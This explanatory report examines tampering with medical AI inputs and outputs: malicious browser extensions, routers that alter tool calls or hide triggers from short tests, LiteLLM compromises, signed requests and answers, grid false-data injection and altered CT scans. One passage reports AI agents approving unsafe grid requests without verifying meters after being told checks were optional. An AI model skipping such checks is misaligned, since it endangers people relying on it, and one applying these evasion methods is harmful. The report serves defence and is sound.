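The security company Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy extension with more than six million users on Chrome, was copying conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. Seven more extensions from the same publisher contained the same code, bringing the total to over eight million users. The code replaced the browser's functions for sending and receiving data, so every question and answer passed through it first. According to its privacy policy, the publisher shared the prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) confirmed the mechanism in a separate analysis.

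Microsoft investigated fake AI assistants with about 900,000 installations and found activity in more than 20,000 organisations. Users could decline the data collection, but later updates switched it back on. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) reports 154 previously unreported malicious extensions among 5,551 AI-themed extensions released over about nine months.

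Koi, G DATA and Microsoft describe browser extensions that copied conversations without changing them. The evidence for altered questions comes from researchers' demonstrations. But an extension that already handles each question before it leaves the browser would need only a small update to alter it, and the user would see no difference.

### Managed devices and approved extensions

The first defence is to control what runs on the computers. G DATA recommends that administrators use central policies to restrict extensions and give each one only the permissions it needs. With an allowlist, staff can install only extensions that the organisation has approved.

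A browser extension's approval can go out of date without anyone noticing. An automatic update on 9 July 2025 added code for copying AI conversations to Urban VPN Proxy, which carried Google's "Featured" badge, a label that requires a review. A group known as ShadyPanda published legitimate extensions for seven years before adding malicious updates, according to Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025). DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes an extension that already had broad permissions and unused infrastructure in place, so a malicious update would not need any new permissions.

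Permissions are also a poor guide to how dangerous an extension is. LayerX's test extension had none, so a scoring system based on permissions would have rated it low-risk. Google has been steering developers towards a more limited way of changing network traffic, in which an extension declares its rules in advance. Yet The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers at Forever Security needed only the permission for this method and one other to take control of the AI assistants in five browser products. That was a demonstration, and Google and Microsoft have fixed the flaws in Chrome and Edge.

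A hospital can avoid most of this risk by opening its assistant only in a separate browser profile with no extensions. This is slightly less convenient for staff, and it doesn't prevent tampering through malware, personal phones or a compromised application server.

### Signing the question at its source

The next defence is to sign the question before it leaves the user's side. In the design from *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), a small program beside the user's AI agent signs each request, and a gateway in front of the model checks the signature. Only those two hold the secret keys, so the check fails if a service between them changes a signed part of the request. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) describes a gateway that rejects any input with a missing or invalid signature before the model processes it. *A2AS* (2025) uses a hash of each prompt and its origin for a similar check, but an attacker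 who can also replace the hash can change the prompt without being detected.

A signature on the doctor's question would not cover the records and documents that the application adds, so each source has to sign its own part. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing every request that an agent derives from the user's question and linking it to the original, so that tampering breaks the chain. An intact chain doesn't prove that the agent understood the question. To check that, the paper proposes a model that scores how far the meaning has drifted, but this model can make mistakes.

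A signature doesn't help if the text was wrong before signing, whether because someone mistyped a weight or because a browser extension added a false one. Moving the signing program out of the browser helps only if the program shows the doctor the text and asks for confirmation, and malware could interfere with that too. Signing is therefore most useful against dishonest or compromised services between the hospital and the model, and least useful against a compromised ward computer.

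### Showing the user what the model received

The remaining defence is to show the doctor the question as the model received it. This would expose the simplest attacks. Ryu and colleagues note that an attacker who alters a prompt must keep the altered version out of the chat window.

A browser extension that can rewrite the question can usually rewrite the display too, so the copy of the question that the doctor checks has to appear somewhere the browser doesn't control, such as a phone or a separate screen. The copy also has to come from the model's end of the connection, because a compromised application server could show the doctor the original question and send the model a different one.

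Few doctors will read several pages of input before each prescription. They are more likely to read a short display of the patient's name and the values that determine the dose, such as the drug, weight and kidney function. But a doctor who doesn't know the patient's weight wouldn't notice if an attacker had invented a reweighing to change it from 58 kg to 85 kg. Software can check more reliably by comparing the values in the model's input with the hospital's records and alerting the doctor when they differ. This would catch the false weight if the record still listed 58 kg, but not if the attacker had also changed the record.

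## Making sure the model's answer reaches the user unchanged

Even if the doctor's question reaches the model intact, someone who controls the intermediary can change a correct 58 mg dose to 85 mg in the answer.

### Why organisations use routers

A router is an intermediary that takes requests in one format and sends each to one of several model providers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to manage keys (secret codes that identify paying customers), cut costs, switch models when one fails and avoid writing separate code for each provider. Resellers also use them to offer access in countries where the providers' own service is restricted or expensive. Many organisations run a similar program, usually called a gateway, on their own servers.

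*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router handles a request. The customer's software sends the request with a key that the router's operator issued. The router checks that key, attaches the key for one of its own accounts with the model provider, and forwards the request. As the answer streams back, the router passes it on and counts the tokens for billing. Like any intermediary between two TLS connections, it handles the text unencrypted. The operator doesn't need to break into anything, because the customer entered the router's address in the software's settings.

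Routers can also form chains. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Crosley (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access to a model from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator, the aggregator uses the commercial router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to the company that hosts the model. Each of them can read and change the text. The developer's computer connects only to the reseller, so TLS can confirm the reseller's identity but provides no information about the others.

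Most software makes it easy to add a router. *Rewriting the Response Path*, whose design for signing requests came up earlier, examines the 60 applications that use OpenRouter most. Of the 25 that were interactive assistants or similar programs, 23 let users enter their own key or a custom address.

### What 428 commercial routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops and 400 free ones from public communities to see how many altered the model's tool calls.

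Crosley describes the procedure, drawing on the full paper. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected the router to a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands can do no damage. The agent worked on randomly chosen tasks that normally lead a model to run commands, install software packages and edit files. The researchers ran every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second AI agent classified each suspicious case as harmless rewriting, possibly malicious or confirmed malicious.

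They also sent bait through the routers, including keys to Amazon's cloud service, which they monitored for use, and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to an attacker's command or package | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

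The wallet held less than $50. The rate was 3.6 percent for paid routers (1 of 28) and 2 percent for free ones, but a single case is weak evidence about the paid market. Even if the 28 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 18 percent.

The counts are probably too low. A router that copied the planted keys without using them would not appear in the table, because customers cannot detect copying alone. Two routers also hid their behaviour from short tests. One changed nothing until it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. A hospital that tested either router with ten questions would have seen nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues could not rule out other triggers that their tests never set off.

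### How an honest router can pass on altered answers

A router run by an honest operator may depend on a dishonest operator's router or on a stolen account. To see how this happens, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether the key had been used by a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain.

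They then set up decoy routers with known weaknesses on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. According to Crosley, the decoys attracted more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people's routers later began sending real customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 sets of credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking anyone. The researchers could have changed what those people's computers did, and the customers could not tell that their requests went through the decoys.

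### How far these results apply to other routers

Liu and colleagues studied cheap and free routers. Most came from Chinese-language shops and communities, and two open-source programs accounted for most of the free ones. They left out services that sell to large organisations, though a hospital would be more likely to use one of those. Their 2 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from a company that is under contract and has a reputation to protect.

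Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested a different group of 20 routers in the autumn. They chose routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal. They sent ordinary requests for code and installation instructions, checked 3,332 answers for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and found no confirmed malicious additions.

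This result is compatible with the earlier one. If 2 percent of all routers were malicious, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sent only single requests with no passwords in them, so they would have missed a router that acted maliciously only when it received a password or a long conversation.

The researchers found that four routers returned tool calls although the request had told the model not to make any. All of the 30 or so calls named a dummy tool that does nothing, and 24 came from one router. None appeared when the researchers repeated the test, and the official services returned none in either round. A faulty format conversion could explain the calls as well as tampering.

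Five routers also reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. On one question, the official count was 36 and three routers reported about 4,417. Either hidden instructions added to every question or false billing would produce this pattern. The customer can't tell which it was, and hidden instructions could change the advice.

### Rewriting a written recommendation

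Neither study looked for altered advice. A tester can spot a changed command in a sandbox when it contacts an unknown server or creates a strange file, but a changed dose has no such effects. To detect one, the tester would need to know the correct answer or put the same question directly to the provider. Models rarely word an answer the same way twice, so the tester would have to compare the doses and ignore the wording. A router could also tamper only with answers that mention a particular drug, since Liu and colleagues list content keywords among the triggers.

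Suppose the model's answer is "58 mg every 12 hours (58 kg × 1 mg/kg)". A router that changed only the dose would leave a visibly wrong multiplication, so it would also have to change the weight or delete the calculation. *Rewriting the Response Path* describes how a router can make the rest of the answer fit such a change by editing one value, then sending the draft back to the same model to smooth the text around it. A statistical test for text from a different source flagged 54 percent of the runs the researchers polished this way. Polishing takes an extra model call, which roughly doubles the tokens used for the answer, so a hospital with its own provider account might notice the increase on its bill.

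The same researchers tested whether altered answers would pass ordinary checks, using their own router and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the models to fix bugs in Django, a widely used web framework, and had the router insert a security flaw into each fix. The altered fixes passed the project's public tests 52 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for unaltered ones. But they failed a hidden security check 69 percent of the time, compared with 10.5 percent for unaltered fixes. The public tests checked whether the software worked, and the inserted flaws barely affected that. Similarly, a doctor who checks only that an answer names the right drug and interval would miss an altered dose of 85 mg.

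There is no public evidence that a commercial router has altered professional advice. Router operators can make money by selling stolen keys and computing time, but not by changing an enoxaparin dose. Advice about purchases or trades would be a more attractive target.

### Gateways that an organisation runs itself

An organisation that runs its own gateway no longer has to trust a router operator, but it has to trust the gateway's software. Three incidents in 2026 involving LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, illustrate this risk.

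On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The code searched the server for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were online for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives times almost three hours apart. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in with credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner used in preparing its releases. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the attack to an installer fetching the wrong package, but LiteLLM's account is closer to the evidence.

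The malicious code stole credentials, and LiteLLM does not report any altered answers. But part of the code was in the program that handles every request and response, so the attackers could have altered answers too.

The other two incidents involved flaws in the genuine software. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how someone with an ordinary account could become an administrator and run their own code on the gateway. Obsidian reported this in February, and a release on 25 April completed the fixes. On 26 August, LiteLLM disclosed that any logged-in user could make the gateway send its provider keys to an address of their choice. Crosley notes that fixed versions had been available since 9 August. The flaw Obsidian found is more serious for accuracy, because anyone who can run code on a gateway can edit every answer that passes through it. The August flaw exposed the keys but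 did not in itself give access to other people's answers.

LiteLLM says that customers who used its official packaged image were not affected by the March attack, because the image installs specific versions of its components and did not pick up the new release. This practice, known as pinning, would have protected a hospital in March but left it exposed by late August if nobody had updated the pinned version. Someone has to be responsible for checking new releases and installing security fixes promptly. LiteLLM now signs its images, so that person can at least confirm where a release came from.

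### What the customer's own software can catch

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router and tested it with four coding agents, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Altered commands reached the agents in a valid form every time, and swapped package names did so 99.6 percent of the time. None of the four agents checked whether the command it received was the one the model had written.

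The researchers then measured three defences that a customer can install without the provider's help. Crosley gives the figures.

A policy gate checks commands against an approved list and blocks those that download from unlisted websites or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky commands or random-looking text, and flags calls with high scores. The third defence is a log of every request and response, which helps investigators after an attack but does not prevent one.

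| Defence | Altered commands caught | Swapped package names caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Anomaly screening, stricter threshold | 43.5% | Almost none | 1% |

All the test commands came from the researchers' own scripts, so real traffic may give different results. The policy gate had a perfect score until the attacker knew about it. The attacker then got past it every time by hosting the harmful program on an approved website or placing it on the computer beforehand. Liu and colleagues still consider the gate the strongest defence that customers can install today, mainly because it stops careless attackers at little cost.

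Anomaly screening is harder to recommend. An agent that makes 10,000 harmless tool calls would set off about 670 false alarms, and a stricter threshold misses most attacks. *Rewriting the Response Path* reports even weaker results for altered code. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the best detector caught 30 percent of the changes in one set of programming problems and 9 percent in the Django fixes. The altered code was ordinary code, so it contained little for a detector to flag.

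A gate can also fail without anyone noticing. In Claude Code, for example, a checking program that crashes or takes too long does not block the call. Crosley advises writing the check so that it refuses anything it cannot read, and confirming that it runs.

These defences do little for a written dose. An approved range for enoxaparin would have to include 85 mg, which is an ordinary dose. But the hospital's server can repeat the calculation by multiplying the recorded weight, 58 kg, by 1 mg per kilogram and comparing the result with the dose in the answer. This would immediately expose a dose altered to 85 mg. The check works only where a simple formula gives the answer, so it can't verify a choice between two drugs.

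### How a provider-signed answer would work

A customer can prove that an answer is the one the model gave only if the provider signs it. Email has used this approach for years under a standard called DKIM, in which the sender's mail server signs each message so that the recipient can detect changes made by servers along the way.

Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the tool call, the reason the model stopped and a random number chosen by the customer. Guan (2026) proposes a signature that ties the customer's request to the complete answer. Combining the two designs for the hospital, the provider would sign

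*b* = (*n*, *m*, *H*(*q*), *H*(*r*)),

where *n* is the random number, *m* is the model's name, *q* is the request, *r* is the answer and *H* is a hash function. The exchange would go as follows.

1. The hospital's server assembles the request *q* from the doctor's question, the recorded weight of 58 kg and the dosing guideline. It adds a new random number *n* and keeps a copy of everything.
2. The model answers "58 mg every 12 hours". The provider's server computes the two hashes and signs *b* with its secret key.
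3. The router forwards the answer and the signature. It can read both, but it cannot produce a valid signature for anything else.
4. The hospital's server computes *H*(*q*) from its own copy of the request and *H*(*r*) from the answer it received. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and confirms that *n* and *m* are the ones it sent. If anything fails to match, it withholds the answer and raises an alert.

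If the router changes 58 mg to 85 mg in the answer, *H*(*r*) no longer matches. If it changes the weight in the request instead, the provider signs the hash of the altered request, which differs from the hospital's copy. A hidden block of instructions, like the one that might explain the extra tokens, would fail the same check, but so would a router's legitimate edits to requests. *VeriRouter* (2026) proposes a way for a router to prove that it made only permitted edits without revealing them, but this also depends on providers signing their answers.

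The random number *n* stops the router from reusing an old answer. Suppose the hospital asks the same question in March and June, and the provider corrects a fault in the model in between. Without *n*, the router could respond in June with the faulty March answer and its genuine signature. The hospital can detect this because the March signature contains a different random number. The provider also has to refuse any random number it has already seen. Because a model's answers vary, the router could otherwise submit the same request fifty times and pass on the worst answer, correctly signed.

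The hospital must also get the provider's public key without going through the router, which could substitute its own key. *Rewriting the Response Path* suggests fetching it directly from the provider's website or including it in the checking software. The software also has to know in advance that the provider signs every answer. Otherwise, a router could delete the signature and the software might accept the unsigned answer. A draft standard submitted to the IETF in August would have providers publish this policy under their own internet domain.

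*Rewriting the Response Path* describes a working version that uses session and turn numbers instead of the random number. It rejected every altered tool call and none of 694 genuine responses. Signing and checking added about 3 milliseconds to answers that typically took almost 18 seconds.

But they left the written text unsigned. Routers often change spacing or the order of fields, and when the researchers signed the prose as well, the check rejected every answer that a router had reformatted. Leaving the text unsigned suits a coding agent, where the harm comes from altered tool calls, but the hospital's dose would be unprotected. The hospital could require a router that passes on answers exactly as received, or it could have the model return the drug, dose and interval as separate fields, which the provider signs and the server displays in a fixed layout.

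Signing also makes streaming awkward, because the provider can't sign an answer until it is complete. The server should wait for the signature before showing a dose, which fits the earlier advice to turn streaming off. As with signed questions, a valid signature does not help if the stored weight was already false.

### Which providers sign their answers

The largest providers do not appear to sign their answers. In April, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. In November, Wu and colleagues wrote that the ordinary router services they tested, which sold models from OpenAI and Anthropic, did not support signing. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Feature Request*, a user asked both companies to sign every reply so customers could detect changes made by routers.

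Some smaller companies do sign their models' answers. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every answer from the EigenAI service, covering the model, the question and the answer. It does not list a random number among the signed parts. The service also joins the parts without separators, so the signature alone does not establish where the question ends and the answer begins.

Phala issues a signed receipt for each answer from its gateway. The gateway runs in attested hardware, which supplies signed evidence of the software it has loaded. The customer's software first checks that evidence, then connects using a key listed in it, and then checks the receipt. Ordinary software skips these steps, so a customer who doesn't install Phala's checking program gets no benefit from the receipts. NanoGPT, which offers similar receipts from a service called RedPill, warns that an answer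 cut off partway cannot be verified. It also warns that receipts usually disappear within a day, so a hospital would need to save each one immediately.

The large providers have held back for reasons other than technical difficulty. The free PyPI package *llm_sign* already signs and checks answers, and *AIR v1* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, defines a standard format for receipts from attested hardware. The blogger meawoppl (2026) suggests a commercial reason, which is that a signed answer is worth more to the customer, but the provider is still paid only once, and customers who can share a trusted answer may ask fewer questions. This is speculation, though it fits the slow progress. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* proposes introducing protections in stages, each of which would give the companies involved an immediate reason to adopt it.

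Another option, proposed in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, is to run the router on attested hardware so that customers can check the router's software before sending anything. The model provider would not have to sign, but the router's operator would have to cooperate, and customers would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

For a hospital buying a system today, the safest choice is a direct connection to the model provider, with no outside router. If the hospital needs to switch between models, it can run its own gateway and keep the software up to date. A router from an online marketplace is unsuitable for clinical work, even if it performs well in a trial.

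## Checking measurements, scans and records before the model uses them

Neither signatures on questions and answers nor a better model helps if the stored weight is already false. Even a model trained on flawless data would propose a dose of 85 mg, because nothing in its input conflicts with a weight of 85 kg.

### Which checks would catch the false weight

The usual safeguard is a range check, which rejects values outside fixed limits, perhaps 30 to 250 kg for an adult. An upper limit low enough to reject 85 kg would also exclude nearly half of the patients in the German study described earlier, who averaged 84 kg. Checking weight against height doesn't help much either. If the patient is 165 cm tall, her body mass index is 21 at 58 kg and 31 at 85 kg, and both are common.

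It is better to compare a new measurement with the patient's own earlier ones. Suppose a patient's weight is entered as 85 kg, but her record shows 59 kg two months ago. A rule that flags any change above 10 percent would catch this 44 percent increase. The rule should also consider the time between weighings, since a gain of 26 kg is possible over five years but very unlikely in two months. The 10 percent limit is only an illustration. Patients with heart failure can gain several kilograms of fluid in days, so a limit that ignored this would produce frequent false alarms.

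An attacker who knows the rule can get around it by changing the earlier weights too, or by raising the weight gradually. Four increases of 10 percent turn 58 kg into 84.9 kg without triggering an alarm. The software should therefore compare each new weight with several older ones, and the hospital should store the older ones where the login used to edit today's weight can't change them.

A second source avoids this problem if it is independent. A nurse can weigh the patient again or ask her what she weighs, since even a rough answer would distinguish 58 kg from 85 kg. The pharmacy's system counts as a second source only if it holds its own measurement. If it copies the weight from the main record, both will show 85 kg. For a patient with no earlier weights, a second measurement is the only one of these checks that is possible.

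### How false meter readings pass a power grid's check

Research on power grids shows precisely what consistency checks can and can't detect. A control room receives readings from meters across the network, and its software calculates the voltages and power flows that fit them best, which engineers call state estimation. There are more meters than unknown quantities, so a faulty reading usually fits badly with the rest.

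In 2009, three computer scientists showed that an attacker can choose false readings that fit perfectly. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the full derivation. They use a simplified linear model of the grid,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities, *e* is the meters' random error, and *H* is a table of numbers that depends on how the grid is connected. The software calculates the estimate

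*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*,

where *W* gives accurate meters more weight. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. If the size of the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data.

Now suppose an attacker adds errors *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of changes the attacker wants to make to the estimate. The new estimate is

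*x̂* + (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*WHc* = *x̂* + *c*,

and the new residual is

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The estimate has moved by exactly *c*, but the residual has not changed, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones will too.

For example, if three equally accurate meters on the same power line read 100, 101 and 99 megawatts, the best estimate is their average, 100. The residuals are 0, 1 and −1, so their combined size is √(0² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.4. If the meters typically err by 1 megawatt and the operator accepts false alarms 5 percent of the time, the threshold is about 2.4.

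| Readings | Estimate | Size of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 99 (true) | 100 | 1.4 | No |
| 110, 101, 99 (10 added to one meter) | 103.3 | 8.3 | Yes |
| 110, 111, 109 (10 added to all) | 110 | 1.4 | No |
| 110, 111, 99 (third meter protected) | 106.7 | 9.4 | Yes |

In this example the attacker has to control all three meters. Real grids can be easier targets, because each unknown quantity affects only a few readings. In a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter could usually shift the estimate of one chosen quantity by any amount after compromising 10 meters. They also note that the attacker needs to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and faults, and that an experienced operator might notice something odd.

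### Which meters to protect

The last row of the table shows why one protected meter defeats the attack on the power line. An undetectable attack has to add the same amount to every reading, so if the attacker can't change the third meter, that amount must be zero.

The operator can't tell from an alarm alone which reading is false. A traditional procedure discards the reading with the largest residual, which here is the unaltered one, 99. Discarding it would leave an estimate of 110.5 and no alarm. The software has to treat the protected meter as more trustworthy than the other two, even though those two agree. The attacker can still hide a small change within the normal error. Adding 1.3 megawatts to each of the two unprotected readings would stay just below the alarm threshold and move the estimate by about 0.9 megawatts.

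Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, proved that protecting a set of meters defends a quantity against undetectable attacks if and only if the operator could calculate that quantity from the protected meters alone. Defending every quantity therefore takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknown quantities, which can mean several hundred in a large grid. They also developed methods for choosing the fewest meters that defend the most important substations, so that a company can start there and add more later.

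Needing to know the grid's layout is less of an obstacle to attackers than it seemed in 2009. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, trained a neural network to produce false readings using past readings and the general equations of alternating current, but not the layout of the particular grid. On six simulated grids, the false readings passed the standard residual test at least as often as genuine readings should, and passed an AI-based detector even more often. Both detectors look for readings that are inconsistent with each other, but the AI-based one learns what is consistent from past data and doesn't explicitly use the physical model of the grid. Few real attackers could alter readings across the whole grid, as the simulated one could, but the result suggests that replacing the residual test with AI won't solve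 the problem.

### When an AI agent and its safety check share the same data

Solar panels raise the voltage on local power lines, so operators cap how much power the panels may feed in. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulates a local grid on which an AI agent proposes raising these caps. Before a proposal takes effect, a separate program calculates the resulting voltages and rejects the proposal if any would be more than 5 percent above normal. In the simulation, an attacker controls the data that the panels send through their manufacturers' cloud services. The agent and the checking program both rely on the same estimate of the grid's state, which is based partly on this data.

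The main test included 147 requests that would have pushed the voltage over the limit.

| Safety check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and residual test | 95% | 3% |
| With an extra 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the solar data source again | 94% | 3% |
| Comparing independent meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
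| Recalculating from independent meters | 3% | 21% |

Asking for the values again failed because the attacker repeated the false ones. Comparing the estimate with readings from four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker didn't control, missed more than half of the unsafe requests because the attacker kept the discrepancies within the meters' normal error.

The most effective check used the independent voltage reading instead of the estimate. Suppose the true voltage is 4.5 percent above normal, the attacker has lowered the estimate to 3.5 percent, and a request would add 1 percent. The ordinary check adds 1 percent to the estimate, gets 4.5 percent, and approves the request. The better check adds 1 percent to the independent reading, gets 5.5 percent, and refuses. This check also rejected 21 percent of safe requests, but Xia had chosen requests close to the limit, and nearly all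 the rejections were within half a percent of it.

A trustworthy reading is of limited use if the software averages it with false ones, as with the three meters on one line. When Xia fed the same four independent readings into the state estimator along with everything else, the readings reversed only about a sixth of the attacker's shift. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimator approved 32 percent of the unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8 percent.

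The check still used the solar data to predict how much the voltage would rise, so an attacker who reported that the panels were already near full output could make the predicted rise too small. This attack got 87 percent of unsafe requests approved. Xia fixed this weakness by starting the prediction from the cap the operator had set. After the fix, attacks designed against the check succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the estimator with the extra readings.

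Xia also tested whether AI agents would check the data without being told to. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually read the independent meters, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the limit. When Xia added a note saying that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. A compulsory check outside the agent blocked all three. These agents were clearly more careful than a program that uses its estimate without checking it, but an operator shouldn't rely on the agent alone to verify the data.

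### Tumours added to and removed from scans

Medical scans are harder to check than weights or voltages, because no simple formula describes what a healthy lung should look like. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that software could change a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, well enough to mislead specialists. Their program cut a small cube out of the scan, used a neural network to fill its centre with either a tumour or healthy tissue, and pasted it back.

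Three radiologists examined 80 lung scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. A prizewinning cancer-screening program was wrong on all 30 scans with added tumours and on 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added tumours still fooled them 60 or 70 percent of the time, and removals 87 or 90 percent (the paper gives both figures for each). The radiologists also suspected some genuine scans and had little confidence in their own judgements. Only ten of these scans were altered, so the percentages are rough, but a warning clearly wasn't enough. The radiologists had far less trouble with crude forgeries, and one identified all ten scans in which the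 researchers had simply pasted in a tumour.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested a hospital's defences, with its permission. They took 30 seconds to hide a small computer under the floor between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network, then intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The hospital used TLS for one of the two transmissions, but had configured it in a way that left the scan readable. The imaging software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said its hospitals didn't normally encrypt this traffic.

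Altering scans has become much easier in the seven years since that experiment. For *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten image editors, including general-purpose ones such as Google's Nano-Banana, to add or remove signs of disease in chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. These editors work from a written description, so an attacker no longer needs to train a neural network on medical images.

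### How well software detects altered scans

Detection programs look for traces that editing software leaves in an image, such as unnatural noise or edges. Each editing tool leaves different traces, so a detector trained on one tool's edits may miss another's. Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *HexMIL* by training a detector on scans altered by one kind of software and testing it on scans altered by others.

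Their detector divides each slice of a scan into small patches and learns how much weight to give each patch, and then each slice, when deciding whether the scan is genuine. The weights form a map of the suspicious area, which a radiologist can inspect. On alterations made by unfamiliar software, its AUC (the measure used earlier for detecting altered questions) was 9.1 points higher than that of the detectors they compared it with. Removals are still hard for some methods to detect because the filled-in area closely resembles healthy tissue.

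Larger test collections now let researchers check a detector against many kinds of alteration. *CTForensics* (2026) contains 75,990 CT images and covers ten image generators. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) covers six types of medical image and twelve generators, and reports a detector that outperformed human experts.

These results don't show that a detector is ready for routine use. Two-thirds of the images in Chen and colleagues' collection are altered, whereas almost none in a hospital would be. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of scans, a hospital that takes 100,000 a year would get about 1,000 false alarms. Detectors make more sense for scans that are already in doubt, such as those in an insurance dispute or those that contradict the patient's symptoms.

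### Changes too small for a person to see

An attacker who wants to fool only the AI can make an adversarial change to a scan instead of drawing a tumour. This change shifts many pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, calculated to change the model's output. Unlike text hidden in a record, which works as an instruction, it contains no words.

*When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the background of a medical image, leaving the diagnostically important part intact. The altered background draws the model's attention and leads it to give a wrong but believable diagnosis. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), imperceptible changes to chest images led models to confuse conditions such as COVID-19 and other lung diseases while reporting high confidence. An attacker could make such changes through a compromised scanner, storage system or network.

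According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), attack methods designed for images don't transfer directly to power grids, because altered meter readings must also obey the laws of physics. Researchers have still adapted these methods to get past both the residual test and an AI-based detector.

A radiologist who looks at an adversarially altered scan still sees the true anatomy and can reject the model's diagnosis, so these alterations are most dangerous where staff read the model's report without opening the scan. Looking at the scan doesn't help if an attacker has added or removed a tumour, because the image itself then shows false anatomy.

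### Signing, measuring again and checking for consistency

A signature made by the scanner would expose both kinds of altered image, since changing even one pixel makes the signature invalid. DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, already has a place for signatures. Mirsky and colleagues considered signing the best way to detect their attack, but in 2019 they had not seen any hospital imaging system use it. A buyer should ask whether the scanner signs its images and whether the software checks the signature before passing an image to the model.

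Signing doesn't help if an attacker controls the signing device, because the device can then sign false data. Mirsky and colleagues mention CT scanners with passwords built into their software, and Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 security flaws in solar equipment and the cloud services behind it.

An independent second measurement can catch that, but only if the difference is larger than the measurement error. When Xia reduced the fixed error of the electricity meters from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, the share of unsafe requests approved fell from 4.0 to 1.4 percent, and the share of safe requests rejected fell from 36 to 9 percent. Some measurements are also much easier to repeat than others. Weighing a patient again takes a minute, but a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation and has to avoid whatever compromised the first. If an attacker adds a tumour to a scan, a biopsy (a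 tissue sample examined in a laboratory) would usually reveal the deception before major treatment. Doctors don't order a biopsy for a tumour they can't see on the scan, so a removed tumour is more likely to go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

Consistency checks need the fewest resources and can run on every record. They catch typing errors and careless attackers, but an attacker who knows the rules and controls enough of the data can pass them, as in the grid attacks.

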